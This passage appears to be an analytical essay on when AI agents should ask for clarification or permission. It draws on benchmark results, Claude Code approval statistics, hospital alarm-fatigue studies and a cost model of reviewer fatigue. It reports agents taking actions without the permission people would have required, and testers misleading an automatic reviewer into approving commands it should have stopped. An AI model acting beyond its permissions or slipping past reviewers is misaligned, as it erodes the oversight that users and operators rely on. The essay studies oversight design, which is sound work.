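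| Model | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Solved with all information given | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 91% | 39% |

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. These are apparently percentages of all tasks solved within three tries. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on that page, about half the leaders' scores, but 24% in the April paper, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

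Training can also improve an agent's questions. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3 32B with a reward for asking well. It received 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and at the end of a task received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database queries and 17 on software engineering. The model also solved more tasks, and training on one kind of task improved its questions on the other.

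Under this reward, finding one gap in a task with four earns 0.3 plus a quarter, or 0.55, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. A designer whose reviewers are expensive would want a larger penalty.

Instructions can change how often an agent asks without retraining, but the effect varies. In Trinh, Luu and colleagues' *HiL-Dynamics* (2026), telling OpenAI's coding agent Codex that it must ask raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7 and the share of tasks it solved from 7% to 53%. Similar wording raised the share solved by Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 12%.

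HiL-Bench counts unnecessary questions but can't show whether they make a person less careful, because its simulated colleague answers the fiftieth question as carefully as the first.

### Asking for permission

An agent can know every relevant fact and still lack permission to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is to move a file to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

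Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149. The majority would have acted in 69 of these and asked for permission in 71. Pochampally tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but none of the current leaders on HiL-Bench. The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where the majority would not have, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the majority would have acted.

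Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models stopped to ask for permission or information during these tasks less often than they had chosen to ask for permission when judging a proposed action. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
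| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. When acting, the models had to come up with the action themselves, and their instructions did not mention permission. Still, a designer who relied on the models' judgements would overestimate the number of requests and underestimate the number of unreviewed mistakes.

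Agreement with the students is also a poor measure of whether a model weighs the stakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with them most often, in 73% of cases, but raising the stakes never changed how often it chose to act. A crude keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the students 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models that Pochampally tested this way were each at least 97% accurate. So if a designer can say when an agent should ask, it makes sense to write that rule down.

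### How people respond to frequent requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of these requests may be harmless, so neither figure proves that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions by Codex would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720, and an attentive person might also have approved nearly all of them.

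Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

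The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Testers who click quickly may also reach 50 requests more often, which could explain part of the decline. Fatigue can't be the only problem, since even the early testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also published these results to support replacing most requests with the classifier.

People can also turn off the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. These users may still be paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual.

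Hospitals have had this problem for longer. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. True alarms often required no action either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

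These figures measure how many alarms staff face but not how they respond, which a later study measured using video at a children's hospital. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond, and that less than 1% of alarms called for action. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that responses were faster early in a shift and when the nurse had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention. This fits the idea that people learn from false alarms to ignore later ones, although an observational study can't rule out other causes.

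### Adding fatigue to the rule

Suppose a reviewer catches a share *r* of the harmful actions that an agent submits. Each request costs *c* in time, and each harmful action that goes ahead causes a loss *L*. If *r* is fixed, Chow's rule is to ask about an action whose chance of harm is *p* when

*rpL* > *c*.

Now suppose that one more request lowers the reviewer's catch rate by *d*, and that the other requests contain *H* harmful actions on average. The extra request is then worthwhile only if

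*rpL* > *c* + *dHL*,

where *r* is the catch rate after the drop. The added term is the expected loss from harmful actions that the reviewer would otherwise have caught. It makes the threshold for asking higher than a fixed cost implies.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Each day an agent considers 10 actions that each have a 20% chance of harm, 40 with a 2% chance and 200 with a 0.5% chance. A harmful action counts as a loss of 500 and a request for review as a loss of 1. In one case, the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions submitted, however many requests the agent makes. In the other, the reviewer catches 70% at 50 requests a day and 40% at 250.

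| Actions the agent asks about | Expected harmful actions among them | Total cost with a steady reviewer | Total cost with a tiring reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| The 10 riskiest | 2.0 | 1,110 | 1,110 |
| The 50 riskiest | 2.8 | 830 | 970 |
| All 250 | 3.8 | 630 | 1,390 |

If the reviewer doesn't tire, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.25%, which covers all 250 actions. But if the reviewer does, the agent should ask about only the 50 riskiest, because asking about the other 200 would, on average, catch 0.4 more harmful actions among those 200 but miss 0.84 more among the 50.

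An agent that defers to a reviewer whenever its model fails a strong test of fit has the same problem, because its needless requests make the reviewer less reliable on the cases that matter.

Few designers will know exactly how a reviewer's catch rate falls as requests increase, so it is simpler to limit requests to a number reviewers can handle well. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove that with a fixed limit on questions, the best policy is to ask where a person's input is expected to reduce the loss most. The limit then determines the threshold for asking. With a limit of 50 requests a day, the agent in the example would ask about the 50 riskiest actions. Their proof takes the benefit of each answer as given, so the designer still has to set a limit low enough for reviewers to stay attentive.

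### When the harm is irreversible

One objection is that false alarms are worth tolerating to prevent a disaster, which is correct if the reviewer stays attentive. Suppose the reviewer keeps catching 80% of harmful requests and each request takes a minute to review. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, asking is worthwhile when the harm is more than 1,250 times as bad as losing that minute. Losing a company's only copy of its customer records could easily be that bad.

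But if reviewers tire, higher stakes don't always justify more requests. In the example, the reviewer catches an average of 1.96 harmful actions a day with 50 requests and only 1.52 with 250. Raising the loss per harmful action from 500 to 50,000 would make the extra requests even more damaging. If the catch rate fell only to 60%, the reviewer would catch 2.28 harmful actions with 250 requests. The extra 200 requests would then prevent 0.32 more harmful actions a day, and would be worth reviewing if each harmful action caused a loss above 625. So the objection holds when the reviewer catches more harmful actions in total with the extra requests, and the loss this prevents exceeds the cost of reviewing those requests.

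Anthropic's classifier shows how hard the first condition can be to meet. Its fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real dangerous actions. If a designer sent the flagged actions to a person, using the first stage alone would produce about 21 times as many false alarms as using both. It would stop more dangerous actions only if the person's catch rate fell by less than about 11% of its initial value. Among Anthropic's testers, the catch rate fell by about 70% between the early requests and those that came after 50 or more others.

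For irreversible actions, a designer can instead block the action automatically and let the agent look for a safer way. Claude Code does this, but goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Bank supervision uses similar graded responses. An automatic reviewer doesn't tire, but it can be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is more realistic if the agent rarely interrupts them for anything else.
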